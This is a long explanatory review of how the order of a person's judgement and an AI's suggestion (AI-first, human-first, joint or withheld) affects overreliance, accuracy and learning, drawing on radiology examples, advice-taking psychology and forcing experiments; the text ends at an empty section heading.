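# Deciding before, after or together with an AI: how the order changes reliance, accuracy and learning

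## Four ways to order a person's judgement and an AI's suggestion

AI decision support is software that gives a person an answer, or information that helps them reach one, and leaves the final decision to them. Doctors use it to read scans, and people use chatbots in much the same way when they consult one before making up their minds. Designers of these systems have to decide whether the suggestion appears before the person answers, afterwards, piece by piece during the work, or not at all. The same model, with the same error rate, can be used in all four arrangements. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) call this sequencing a critical but poorly understood part of the design.

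### One X-ray, four orders

A radiologist opens the chest X-ray of a patient who has become short of breath. She has to rule out a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), which can show as only a faint line. Her hospital has an AI system that colours suspicious areas with a heatmap and adds a verdict, in this case "pneumothorax, left side".

In the *AI-first* order, the heatmap appears when she opens the film, or at least before she answers. She looks at the left lung already knowing that the software has flagged it. She can still disagree, and she can check the right lung as carefully as she likes, but she can no longer find out what she would have concluded from the film alone. She records only her final answer.

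In the *human-first* order, the doctor reads the film alone and records a provisional answer, such as "no pneumothorax", before she sees the AI's heatmap and verdict. She can then compare the two answers and revise or keep her diagnosis, but the provisional answer stays on record. Six intensive-care doctors worked this way in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*. They judged each side of the chest unaided, looked at the same film with the heatmap, and entered a final diagnosis before moving on. Sometimes the software's certification determines the order. The software in *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* is approved as a second opinion, so physicians read the film first and check the software's output afterwards.

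*From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which uses the same two names, counts answering first as a form of *cognitive forcing*, an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice. Having to request the suggestion or wait for it are other such steps. A wait alone does not make a design human-first. If the heatmap appears after thirty seconds, the radiologist may not have formed a view by then, and any view they have formed has not been recorded.

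*Joint* work needs a system that can hold a conversation. She types that she sees a thin line near the top of the left lung and asks what it might be. The system suggests a pneumothorax or a fold of skin. She asks which features would distinguish the two, checks the film for them, and gets a reply based on what she reports. Advice arrives throughout the exchange, and both her judgement and the AI's answer can change until she signs. In the AI-first and human-first orders, the software reaches its answer without her input.

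When the hospital *withholds* the recommendation, she reads the film without it and signs her report. She can change her mind, but nothing from the AI will prompt her to. A hospital may do this always or only in chosen cases. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a scheme that sorts cases by complexity and clarity and sends some to a radiologist alone, some to the AI alone and the rest to both. A radiologist who knows the sorting rule can infer something about a case from the lack of a recommendation. The hospital can also withhold the recommendation but still show her other information from the AI. In what Miller calls evaluative AI, a framework that *From Evidence to Decision* explores, the software presents evidence for and against the diagnoses she is considering, and she decides between them.

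Some designs combine features of two orders. ExtendAI, a tool presented in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), responds by building on the reasons the user has already given for a decision. The person goes first, as in the human-first order, but the AI's contribution depends on what the person wrote, as in joint work.

The terms in this field are confusing. Radiologists say "concurrent reader" for AI-first use and "second reader" for human-first use, as Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. Radiologists use "first reader" for a third arrangement, in which the software goes through the images and the radiologist looks only at the spots it has marked. In the RSNA article, "AI-first" can mean that software prepares the patient's history before the radiologist interprets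 the images, without suggesting a diagnosis.

In all four orders, a person makes the decision. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of assistance from combination, where a formula merges the human's prediction with the model's, and from delegation, where a rule assigns each case to the human or the model. Withholding the AI's suggestion in selected cases is close to delegation, because some rule has to select the cases.

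### Following the AI too much or too little

*Overreliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, such as when the heatmap marks a skin fold and the radiologist reports a pneumothorax. *Underreliance* is rejecting the AI when it is right, such as when the software marks a real pneumothorax and the radiologist reports a clear chest.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) expresses these as two fractions. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person's decision matches, and underreliance is the share of its right answers that the decision differs from. Both are necessary because a person can bring overreliance to zero by rejecting every suggestion, or underreliance to zero by accepting every one.

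Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) point out a weakness of the fractions in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. Suppose the radiologist reports a pneumothorax where there is only a skin fold, and the AI made the same mistake. She may have followed the AI, or she may have misread the fold on her own. To tell which, a researcher has to know what she thought before she saw the AI's suggestion.

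### The judge-advisor design

Psychologists measured that earlier opinion long before they had AI systems to test. They used the judge-advisor design, which researchers trace to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* by Sniezek and Buckley (1995). One participant, the judge, answers alone, receives an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* describes a procedure in which the adviser answers independently, so the adviser can influence the judge but the judge can't influence the adviser.

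Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and found this sequence typical of laboratory work. The judges are mostly students or laypeople. They usually have no say in whether they get advice, do not know the adviser, and finish within minutes. Their situation is rather different from that of a radiologist who has worked with the same software for two years.

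For numerical questions the design yields a simple measure, the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − provisional) / (advice − provisional)

If a judge estimates 40, receives advice of 70 and settles on 55, the judge has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the advice, so the weight is 15/30, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it fully.

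The weight can't be calculated when the advice equals the provisional answer, because the formula divides by zero. When the two are merely close, the weight can be extreme. For example, a provisional answer of 40, advice of 42 and a final answer of 46 give a weight of 3. Averages can also hide differences between people, since a group average of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway to the advice, or from half the group adopting it and half ignoring it. The weight also measures how far people moved, not whether they were right to move. Going from 40 to 55 is an improvement if the correct answer is 60, but a mistake if it is 42.

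A radiologist cannot settle halfway between "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", so experiments with yes-or-no questions count how often people change their answer. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used the judge-advisor design with AI advisers. Participants read a short profile and predicted, for example, whether the person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They rated their confidence, saw an AI prediction with an explanation (or several, in some groups), and predicted again. Each AI was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), and the researchers chose tasks on which people alone get 60 to 70% right, so the AIs were about as accurate as the participants were expected to be.

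With a provisional answer, the AI's answer, a final answer and the truth, every yes-or-no case falls into one of eight patterns:

| Provisional answer | AI | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person switched to a right suggestion |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person held on to a mistake: underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person withstood a wrong suggestion |
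| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gave up a right answer: overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both made the same mistake; the simple fraction counts it as overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The person changed course although the AI agreed |
| Right | Right | Right | Both were right throughout |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The person dropped a right answer that the AI shared |

The top four rows, where the person and the AI disagree at the start, carry most of the information about reliance. Casolin and colleagues describe two measures, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed, that use only those rows. The first is the share of cases in which the person switches when their provisional answer is wrong and the AI is right. The second is the share in which the person keeps their provisional answer when it is right and the AI is wrong. Suppose a radiologist and her software disagree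 on 20 films, and the software is right on 12 of them while she is right on the other 8. If she switches on 9 of the 12, she gains nine right answers and the first measure is 0.75. If she keeps her answer on only 4 of the 8, she loses four right answers and the second measure is 0.5.

Hospitals could collect the same patterns from daily work. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) argues that the human's answer, the AI's answer and the final answer are all observable in such workflows, and that later validation or expert consensus establishes the truth. All three answers are observable only where the workflow has the person answer first.

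### What an AI-first condition hides

When the adviser is an AI, the judge's usual sequence is the human-first order. The classic method for studying advice, and its measures, therefore belong to just one of the orders that a designer wants to compare.

Researchers cannot compute a weight of advice in an AI-first condition, because participants give no provisional answer. Suppose a participant sees the AI's suggestion of 70 and answers 55. The weight is 0.5 if they would have answered 40 without the AI, 0.25 if they would have answered 50, and 0 if they would have answered 55 anyway. The experimenter records the same data in all three cases. Asking for a provisional answer first would turn the condition into a human-first one. It may also change the result, since a recorded answer can act as an anchor, a first figure that pulls later ones towards it.

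Formal theory has the same problem. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to the person's own prediction before the AI's recommendation, and uses it to calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do by combining the two. But some people have no real prediction to give. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) distinguished decision-makers who form a view before hearing from others from those who know almost nothing and can only combine what they hear. If someone's initial estimate is a blind guess, weight of advice mostly measures how readily they abandon it.

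Studies that compare orders therefore have to compare groups. They randomly assign people to AI-first, human-first or no AI, give everyone the same cases, and compare only final answers, because every group gives them. One measure is how often those answers agree with the AI's, but this means little without a baseline. If a radiologist is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, software is right on 90%, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 74% of cases even when neither influences the other.

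Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right is more informative. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) does this with people who check factual claims. Overreliance shows up there when assisted people do worse than unassisted people on the claims the AI got wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies court rulings against defendants who never responded. It counts the cases in which assisted reviewers accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right.

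A little algebra then gives an estimate of the missing switches. On the films the AI gets right, unaided readers have accuracy *u* and AI-first readers have accuracy *a*. If nobody drops a right answer that the AI shares, the AI has corrected a share (*a* − *u*) / (1 − *u*) of the mistakes people would have made. With *u* at 60% and *a* at 80%, that is half of them. On the films the AI gets wrong, if accuracy falls from 70% unaided to 56% with the AI, people have lost a fifth of the answers they would have had right, again assuming that nobody drops an answer the AI shares. These estimates are for the group and don't show which radiologist switched on which film.

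The AI's wrong answers are also scarce. Software that is right 95% of the time makes about five mistakes in 100 films, which leaves very few cases for measuring overreliance. Experimenters can add more mistakes, but then participants are working with a worse AI than the real one.

Joint work is even harder to score. The AI's replies depend on what the person typed, so two radiologists with the same film can receive different suggestions, and the set of films the AI got right can differ between them. This may partly explain why the older literature has so little on joint work. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) sorted the forms of AI assistance in papers from four computing conferences between 2018 and 2021, found few in which the person and the AI interact, and left those out of its model of how assistance affects decisions.

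### Four outcomes that can pull apart

The order can affect, for better or worse, how accurate the current decision is, how much the person relies on right and wrong suggestions, how long the decision takes, and how well the person later decides without the AI.

Changing the order can reduce overreliance and still lower accuracy. In the earlier example, the radiologist working alone would disagree with the software on 20 films, and the software is right on 12 of them. Under one order, she ends up with the software's answer on 10 of those 12 films and on 4 of the other 8, a net gain of six right answers over working alone. Under another, she ends up with it on 6 of the 12 and 1 of the 8, a net gain of five. Overreliance falls from four films to one, but underreliance rises from two to six, so she makes one more mistake in total. Whether the second order is worse depends on how much harm each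 mistake does, since a missed pneumothorax and a needless chest drain harm patients in different ways.

Saving time can conflict with either goal. The human-first order adds a step to reading every film, including the many on which the radiologist and the software would have agreed anyway. A joint session has no set endpoint, so it can run long.

Measuring later skill requires a separate test without the AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) scores people at the board game Othello once with an assistant and again without one. Advice can teach by letting a person see how someone else would answer, which *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) calls a neglected advantage of taking it. But advice can also take over the step that a trainee needs to practise. A trainee who copies every correct verdict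 scores as well as the software while it is running, so researchers who measure only assisted performance would wrongly count this as a success.

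## What psychology and probability predict

In research on judgement, people who see an answer first tend to stay near it, even when it is poor. This is a reason for designers to hold the AI's answer back. But people who have already formed their own view tend to give other opinions too little weight, which is a reason to show the answer early. Which tendency does more harm depends largely on how accurate the AI is compared with the person.

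### The pull of the AI's answer

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, observed that people often estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually too little. They called the result anchoring. In one demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

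An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. The group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250. The group that saw the same numbers in ascending order, where the first few steps give a much smaller result, gave a median of 512.

The anchoring effect has held up well. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, and the difference stayed large after correction for publication bias. A preprint of the same analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, lists conditions that weaken or remove anchoring, including random anchors, incentives and knowledge of the subject. An AI's suggestion is not random, so the first condition does not apply. Knowledge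 might protect a radiologist better than a student, and researchers have since measured anchoring in radiologists directly. The cause of anchoring is less settled. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that people start at the anchor and adjust in one direction.

An AI that is usually right provides a lot of information about the case, unlike a wheel of fortune, which provides none about African countries. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, prefers to call anchoring a heuristic that can backfire. When pricing a four-bedroom house, for example, the recent sale price of the three-bedroom house next door is a good starting point. Similarly, staying close to the AI's answer does harm only when the person would have done better without it.

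AI-first also saves effort, because checking an answer is easier than producing one, and skipping the check is easier still. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could decline to answer. In one comparison without money at stake, they declined 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. Across three of the experiments, payment also made people override the AI more often, and their accuracy improved. Apparently, some people who followed the AI when they weren't paid for accuracy could have done better but didn't think it was worth the effort.

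Advice that comes first can push people's estimates away from it as well as pull them towards it. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared the two orders in five studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of them, in which people guessed the age of someone in a photograph. For 605 participants, the advice was the median guess of a separate pool of people, so it was fairly good, and half of them saw it before the photograph. That half trusted the advice less than the people who guessed first did, and settled on an age somewhat above or below it. Rader and colleagues call this the push-away effect. They also found that people who got advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for further cues.

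Another experiment, with 1,232 participants, included bad advice, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who saw the bad number first anchored on it. They therefore stayed too close to bad advice and moved too far from good advice, and those who had guessed first were more accurate. Both groups did better than people who got no advice. The result favours human-first, though the advice was only a number, and the group equivalent to AI-first saw it before the photograph.

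### The pull of one's own answer

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used the term *egocentric discounting* for people's tendency to give advice less weight than their own opinion. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. This could hurt an AI's reputation more when people decide first, because they can compare each suggestion with their own answer.

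In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) measured the discount by asking 30 students to guess the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. Each then saw another student's guess, drawn at random, and could revise their own. The advisers were about as good as the people they advised, with average errors of 50 and 56 years, so a sensible weight of advice would have been near 0.5, but the students gave it 0.27 on average. The better-informed half gave 0.20 and the rest 0.33, so people had some idea of how much they knew.

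People generally give advice less weight than their own opinion. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) pooled 129 datasets with more than 17,000 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality.

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know their own reasons and how strong those reasons are, but get only the adviser's conclusion. If so, people should discount an AI's advice less when it gives reasons they can check than when it gives only a verdict. An Oxford thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, suggests that people bring this habit to the laboratory from ordinary life, where it serves them well because trusting too much can do harm.

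Nearly all of this work used human advisers, but the findings seem to carry over to AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines an earlier experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which participants gave a judgement, received advice labelled as human or AI, and judged again. They revised their judgements in much the same way under either label. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 students forecast the results of municipal tasks before and after advice. The average weight of advice was 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

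Discounting the AI advice made the students less accurate, because the advice was better than their own forecasts. In later rounds of the same game, which had two AI advisers, a plain average of the advisers' forecasts missed by 25.0 points, while the students' final forecasts missed by 30.3.

#### Advice that is far from one's own view

If people discount advice most when it is far from their own answer, the human-first order has another drawback, because people who have made large mistakes would discount good advice the most. Yaniv found that better-informed participants did discount distant advice most, giving a weight of 0.33 to near advice, 0.27 to intermediate advice and 0.17 to far advice. Less-informed participants showed no clear pattern.

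Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, replied that three broad categories of distance were too coarse to show the shape of the effect. In six experiments, they found that people gave little weight to advice that was very near to or very far from their own estimate. People often ignored very near advice, though it made them more confident. They moved a smaller fraction of the way towards far advice, but the absolute shift kept growing with distance. A person with a very wrong estimate therefore still moves further than one with a slightly wrong estimate, but not far enough.

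With AI advisers the distance discount is harder to find. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people with investing experience ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and ranked them again. Those who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it, and the share of the gap they closed did not depend on where they started. However, the AI argued its case over several messages instead of just showing a number, and none of the rankings was objectively right. A yes-or-no diagnosis also has no distance in this sense, because a doctor who disagrees with the AI can only be more or less sure of her own answer.

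#### Reversing a recorded answer

A common worry about human-first is that people dislike changing an answer they have put on record. Yaniv accepts that commitment is a powerful motive but doubts that it explains why people discounted advice in his experiments. Commitment grows stronger when people have to justify themselves, admit past mistakes or save face, but his participants typed their answers privately into a computer and earned money for being right.

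*Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) provides a stronger test. In the first study, some students estimated the calories in various foods, saw five other people's estimates for each and then revised their own. Others never learned which food the question was about and had to answer from six estimates for "food D" alone. This second group was more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories against 76, because they weighted the estimates more evenly. They were also less confident. A simple average of the six estimates would have beaten both groups, with an error of about 55.

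In the second study, students saw the name of the food and six estimates together and gave a single answer, without first recording their own estimate. This is the AI-first order, with people in place of the AI. Their average error was again 76, so writing down an estimate first had apparently made no difference. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people form a view as soon as they know the question and then favour opinions close to it.

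So seeing the AI's answer first does not free people from their own first impressions, at least when they can also see the case. Hiding the case removes those impressions, but no hospital would want a doctor to diagnose from the AI's output without looking at the image. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel add that discounting advice is not a mistake when the decision-maker knows more than the advisers.

The laboratory evidence against commitment is also limited, because Yaniv's experiments lacked the conditions that he names as the sources of commitment. Those conditions may be present at work. For example, a radiologist's provisional answer may stay in a file that colleagues, managers or a court can read, and she may have to explain why she changed it.

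### What a separate opinion is worth

Two estimates are better than one because their errors partly cancel. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate some quantity, neither is biased upwards or downwards, and the errors of each have a standard deviation of σ. Write ρ for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both always miss by the same amount in the same direction. Then

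variance of the average = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

If the person's and the AI's errors each have a standard deviation σ of 10, the average of their two estimates has a typical error of 7.1 when the errors are independent, 8.7 when their correlation ρ is 0.5, and 10 when ρ is 1, in which case the second estimate adds nothing. When the person and the AI differ in accuracy, with standard deviations σ_H and σ_A, the variance of the average's error is (σ_H² + σ_A² + 2ρσ_Hσ_A) / 4.

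Seeing the AI's answer first raises the correlation. Say the person alone would have missed by *h* and the AI misses by *a*, with independent errors of equal typical size. If the AI's answer draws the person a fraction *w* of the way towards it, the person now misses by (1 − *w*)*h* + *wa*. Part of the AI's error has become the person's, and the correlation between them is

ρ = *w* / √((1 − *w*)² + *w*²)

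A pull of 0.3 toward the AI's answer gives a correlation of 0.39 between the person's error and the AI's, and a pull of 0.5 gives 0.71. Averaging the two answers then counts the AI's error twice, once in its own answer and once in the person's. With σ at 10 and a pull of 0.5, the average has a typical error of 7.9, compared with 7.1 if the person had answered independently.

This matters most when someone uses the person's answer as a second opinion on the AI's. For example, Nalisnick and colleagues examine a formula for combining the two that assumes the person's response is unrelated to the model's output for a given true answer. That assumption no longer holds if the person has just read the output.

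When an AI-first user gives one final answer, it isn't averaged with anything else, so its accuracy depends on whether they give the AI the right weight. If the person and the AI are equally good, the best weight on the AI is 0.5 and the typical error is 7.1. A human-first user who gives the AI the usual weight of 0.37 has a typical error of 7.3, so discounting the AI's answer barely increases the error. This fits Yaniv's calculation that raising his participants' weights by their average shortfall would have made them only 3 to 6% more accurate.

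Giving the AI too little weight adds a lot of error when the AI is much more accurate than the person. Suppose the person's typical error is 20 and the AI's is 10. The best weight on the AI is then 0.8, which reduces the error to 8.9. A straight average of the two gives 11.2, which is worse than the AI alone, and the usual weight of 0.37 gives 13.1. In this case, a strong pull towards the AI would improve the answer.

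Advice can also lose its independence when the adviser hears the person's view before answering. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who think a decision through before asking for advice are more likely to reveal their conclusion when they ask. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), people who included their own estimate in the request gained less from averaging it with the advice, because they and their advisers then shared errors. The same can happen with a chatbot if users include their own view in the prompt.

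### When answering first pays

For yes-or-no questions, we can make the comparison by counting cases. Suppose an AI is right in 85% of cases and a person alone in 70%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, on average, both are right in 59.5, only the AI is right in 25.5, only the person is right in 10.5, and both are wrong in 4.5.

Suppose that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with, so users are right in all of the 59.5 cases in 100 that both they and the AI would get right alone. AI-first users adopt the AI's answer in 90% of the 25.5 cases where it would correct them and in 70% of the 10.5 cases where it would mislead them, so they score 59.5 + 22.95 + 3.15 = 85.6. Human-first users are warier and adopt it in 60% and 30% of those cases, so they score 59.5 + 15.3 + 7.35 = 82.15. Having users answer first cuts overreliance by more than half, but they get 3.45 fewer cases right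 in 100 and score below the 85 that the AI would have scored alone.

To see what human-first needs in order to win, call the share of the 25.5 cases in which people adopt the AI's answer their *warranted agreement*. Each percentage point of warranted agreement they lose costs 0.255 of a case. Each point of overreliance they shed gains 0.105. Human-first therefore pays only if

fall in overreliance / fall in warranted agreement > 25.5 / 10.5 ≈ 2.4

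In the example, overreliance falls by 40 points and warranted agreement by 30, a ratio of only 1.3. If overreliance had fallen by the same 40 points but warranted agreement by only 16.5, from 90% to 73.5%, human-first would have broken even on accuracy.

When errors are independent, the break-even ratio is simply the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. Here that is 85/15 over 70/30. The same adoption rates give quite different results as the AI changes:

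| AI accuracy (person alone: 70%) | AI right, person wrong | Person right, AI wrong | Break-even ratio | AI-first score | Human-first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 21 | 1.0 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| 85% | 25.5 | 10.5 | 2.4 | 85.6 | 82.15 |
| 95% | 28.5 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 93.2 | 86.05 |

Answering before seeing the AI's answer gets about two more cases in 100 right when the AI is no more accurate than the person, but seven fewer when the AI is 95% accurate. With the 95% accurate AI, even if answering first removed overreliance completely, it would gain only 2.45 cases in 100, and a drop of about nine percentage points in warranted agreement would cancel that gain. The table holds adoption rates fixed to show the effect of accuracy alone, but in practice they would probably shift as people learned how accurate the AI was.

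Making people generally more sceptical can never help when the AI is more accurate than they are. If both adoption rates fall by 20 points, the ratio of the two falls is 1, which is below break-even for any such AI. To help, answering first has to make people more selective, so that they reject the AI mainly where it is wrong. Yaniv found some selectivity in a study where half the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Better-informed participants gave advice far from their own estimate a weight of 0.27 when it was helpful and 0.18 when it was not. Less-informed participants gave such advice slightly more weight when it was unhelpful (0.34) than when it was helpful (0.29).

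The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong suggestion did three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even ratio for the 85% AI would drop from 2.4 to 0.8, and human-first would be the better order.

A hospital could send a case to another reader when the provisional answer differs from the AI's, a use the scores also leave out. In the 85% example, that would be 36 cases, including 10.5 of the AI's 15 mistakes. AI-first users end up disagreeing with the AI in only 5.7 cases, including 3.15 of its mistakes.

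All these figures assume independent errors, but a faint line on an X-ray may mislead both the radiologist and the software. Suppose both are wrong in 9.5 cases in 100 instead of 4.5, a correlation of about 0.3, while their accuracies stay at 70% and 85%. The cases where only the AI is right then fall from 25.5 to 20.5, and those where only the person is right fall from 10.5 to 5.5. The break-even ratio rises from 2.4 to 3.7. If the person made every mistake that the AI made, answering first could not prevent any errors. If the two are equally accurate, the ratio stays at 1 whatever the correlation, but the order matters in fewer cases as the correlation rises.

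A person's errors overlap less with the AI's when the person knows something the AI doesn't. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a doctor who has looked after the same patient for years. In the invented example, if the person and the AI never erred on the same case, the ratio would be 30 to 15. The human-first order would then have to cut overreliance only twice as much as it cuts warranted agreement.

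## Experiments with laypeople on short decisions

Under the break-even rule, answering first improves accuracy only if it reduces people's acceptance of the AI's wrong suggestions much more than their acceptance of its right ones. Most early tests of this took place online, where researchers paid members of the public a small fee to make a few dozen quick decisions. Researchers usually simulated the AI so they could choose how often it erred and in what way.

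### Judging defendants

Green and Chen ran the best-known early comparison in 2019. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Some never saw the algorithm's estimate, some saw it first, and some gave their own estimate before seeing it and could then revise their answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants who answered first were the most accurate. But the gain was small, and a similar study by Fogliato and others in 2021 found no difference between the orders.

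Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and others in which all participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend before seeing a program's prediction. They knew the program was right 68% of the time, and they changed their answers in only a minority of cases. This may be due to the program's modest accuracy, the order, or both.

In the first of two experiments, Agudo and colleagues had 150 people in Spain each judge three criminal cases, with seven witness statements per case. About half saw an AI's estimate of whether guilt was likely or unlikely, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement. The rest judged first and saw the estimate afterwards. The AI was fictitious, and its estimate fitted the statements in the first two cases but contradicted them in the third.

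A wrong AI estimate reduced accuracy more when people saw it before judging. However, the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from seeing the estimate first. Five of the seven statements in each case pointed clearly to one verdict, so people had little need of the AI when it was right.

### The meal experiment

Doctors had used cognitive forcing for years, in the form of checklists and diagnostic time-outs, before Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely examine each suggestion and its explanation, and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is and follow or ignore it accordingly. An explanation can then increase overreliance just by making the AI look competent. Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think about each suggestion instead of relying on that general impression.

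Their participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI recommended a swap and showed the estimated carbohydrate saving and flavour match. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and recommended removing one that was already low in carbohydrate.

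Two designs were AI-first. One showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and the other added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three designs used forcing:

- *Update*: people answered, then saw the suggestion and could revise. This is the human-first order.
- *Wait*: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- *On demand*: people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

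Some participants worked without AI. The analysis included 199 people, who each completed two sets of twelve scored meals, with a different design for each set. The AI was wrong on three meals in each set.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
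| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who removed the right ingredient, but people in the forcing group still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all meals, the forcing and plain-explanation groups were about equally accurate, and both were much less accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

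The averages in the table imply that, on the meals where the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient roughly 40% of the time alone, 72% with plain explanations and 67% with forcing. Compared with plain explanations, forcing therefore gained 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 points on the other three-quarters, which nearly cancel out. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar explanation, that forcing also reduced reliance on the AI's correct predictions.

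When the AI was wrong, people lost about 84% of the right answers they would have given alone if they saw plain explanations, and 45% with forcing. When the AI was right, its suggestions corrected about 54% of people's mistakes with plain explanations and 45% with forcing. Overreliance thus fell between four and five times as far as warranted agreement, and under the break-even rule, the ratio needed for these people and this AI was a little under four. Forcing therefore seems to have made people more selective, by just enough to offset the corrections they missed, but the averages are rounded and the margin is too thin to trust.

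Later papers often cite the experiment as evidence for answering first, without mentioning that its main figures pool all three forcing designs. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit could have come from answering first, waiting, having to ask, or some combination. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for answering first than those papers suggest. A 2026 paper on AI writing plans attributes the benefit to making people consider why the AI might be wrong, which none of the three designs asked them to do.

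### Who benefits and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues report that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people made the best decisions with the designs they trusted and liked least. This is a correlation between ratings and performance, and comparing the two kinds of design directly showed milder differences. People rated forcing as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their ratings of trust, liking and difficulty did not differ significantly. They liked working without AI least and found it hardest.

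The researchers also used four questions to measure *need for cognition*, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys mental effort, and split the participants at the median. Among people high in the trait, forcing raised the share who removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong from 8% to 29%. Among people low in it, the share rose almost as much, from 9% to 26%.

A gap appears only on the stricter measure, which also required the replacement to be the best one. People high in need for cognition improved from 2% to 11%, while the low group's rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing might widen the gap between the two groups. This concern is reasonable, but the effect is not established, because the conclusion rests on a handful of fully correct answers and on separate tests of each group. The high group, which gained more,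 also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the plain ones, while the low group had no significant preference.

The trait has nevertheless become a standard measure in this research. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people high in it also benefited more from seeing an explanation without a recommendation. This makes sense if both designs leave more of the thinking to the person.

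### The two orders against the clock

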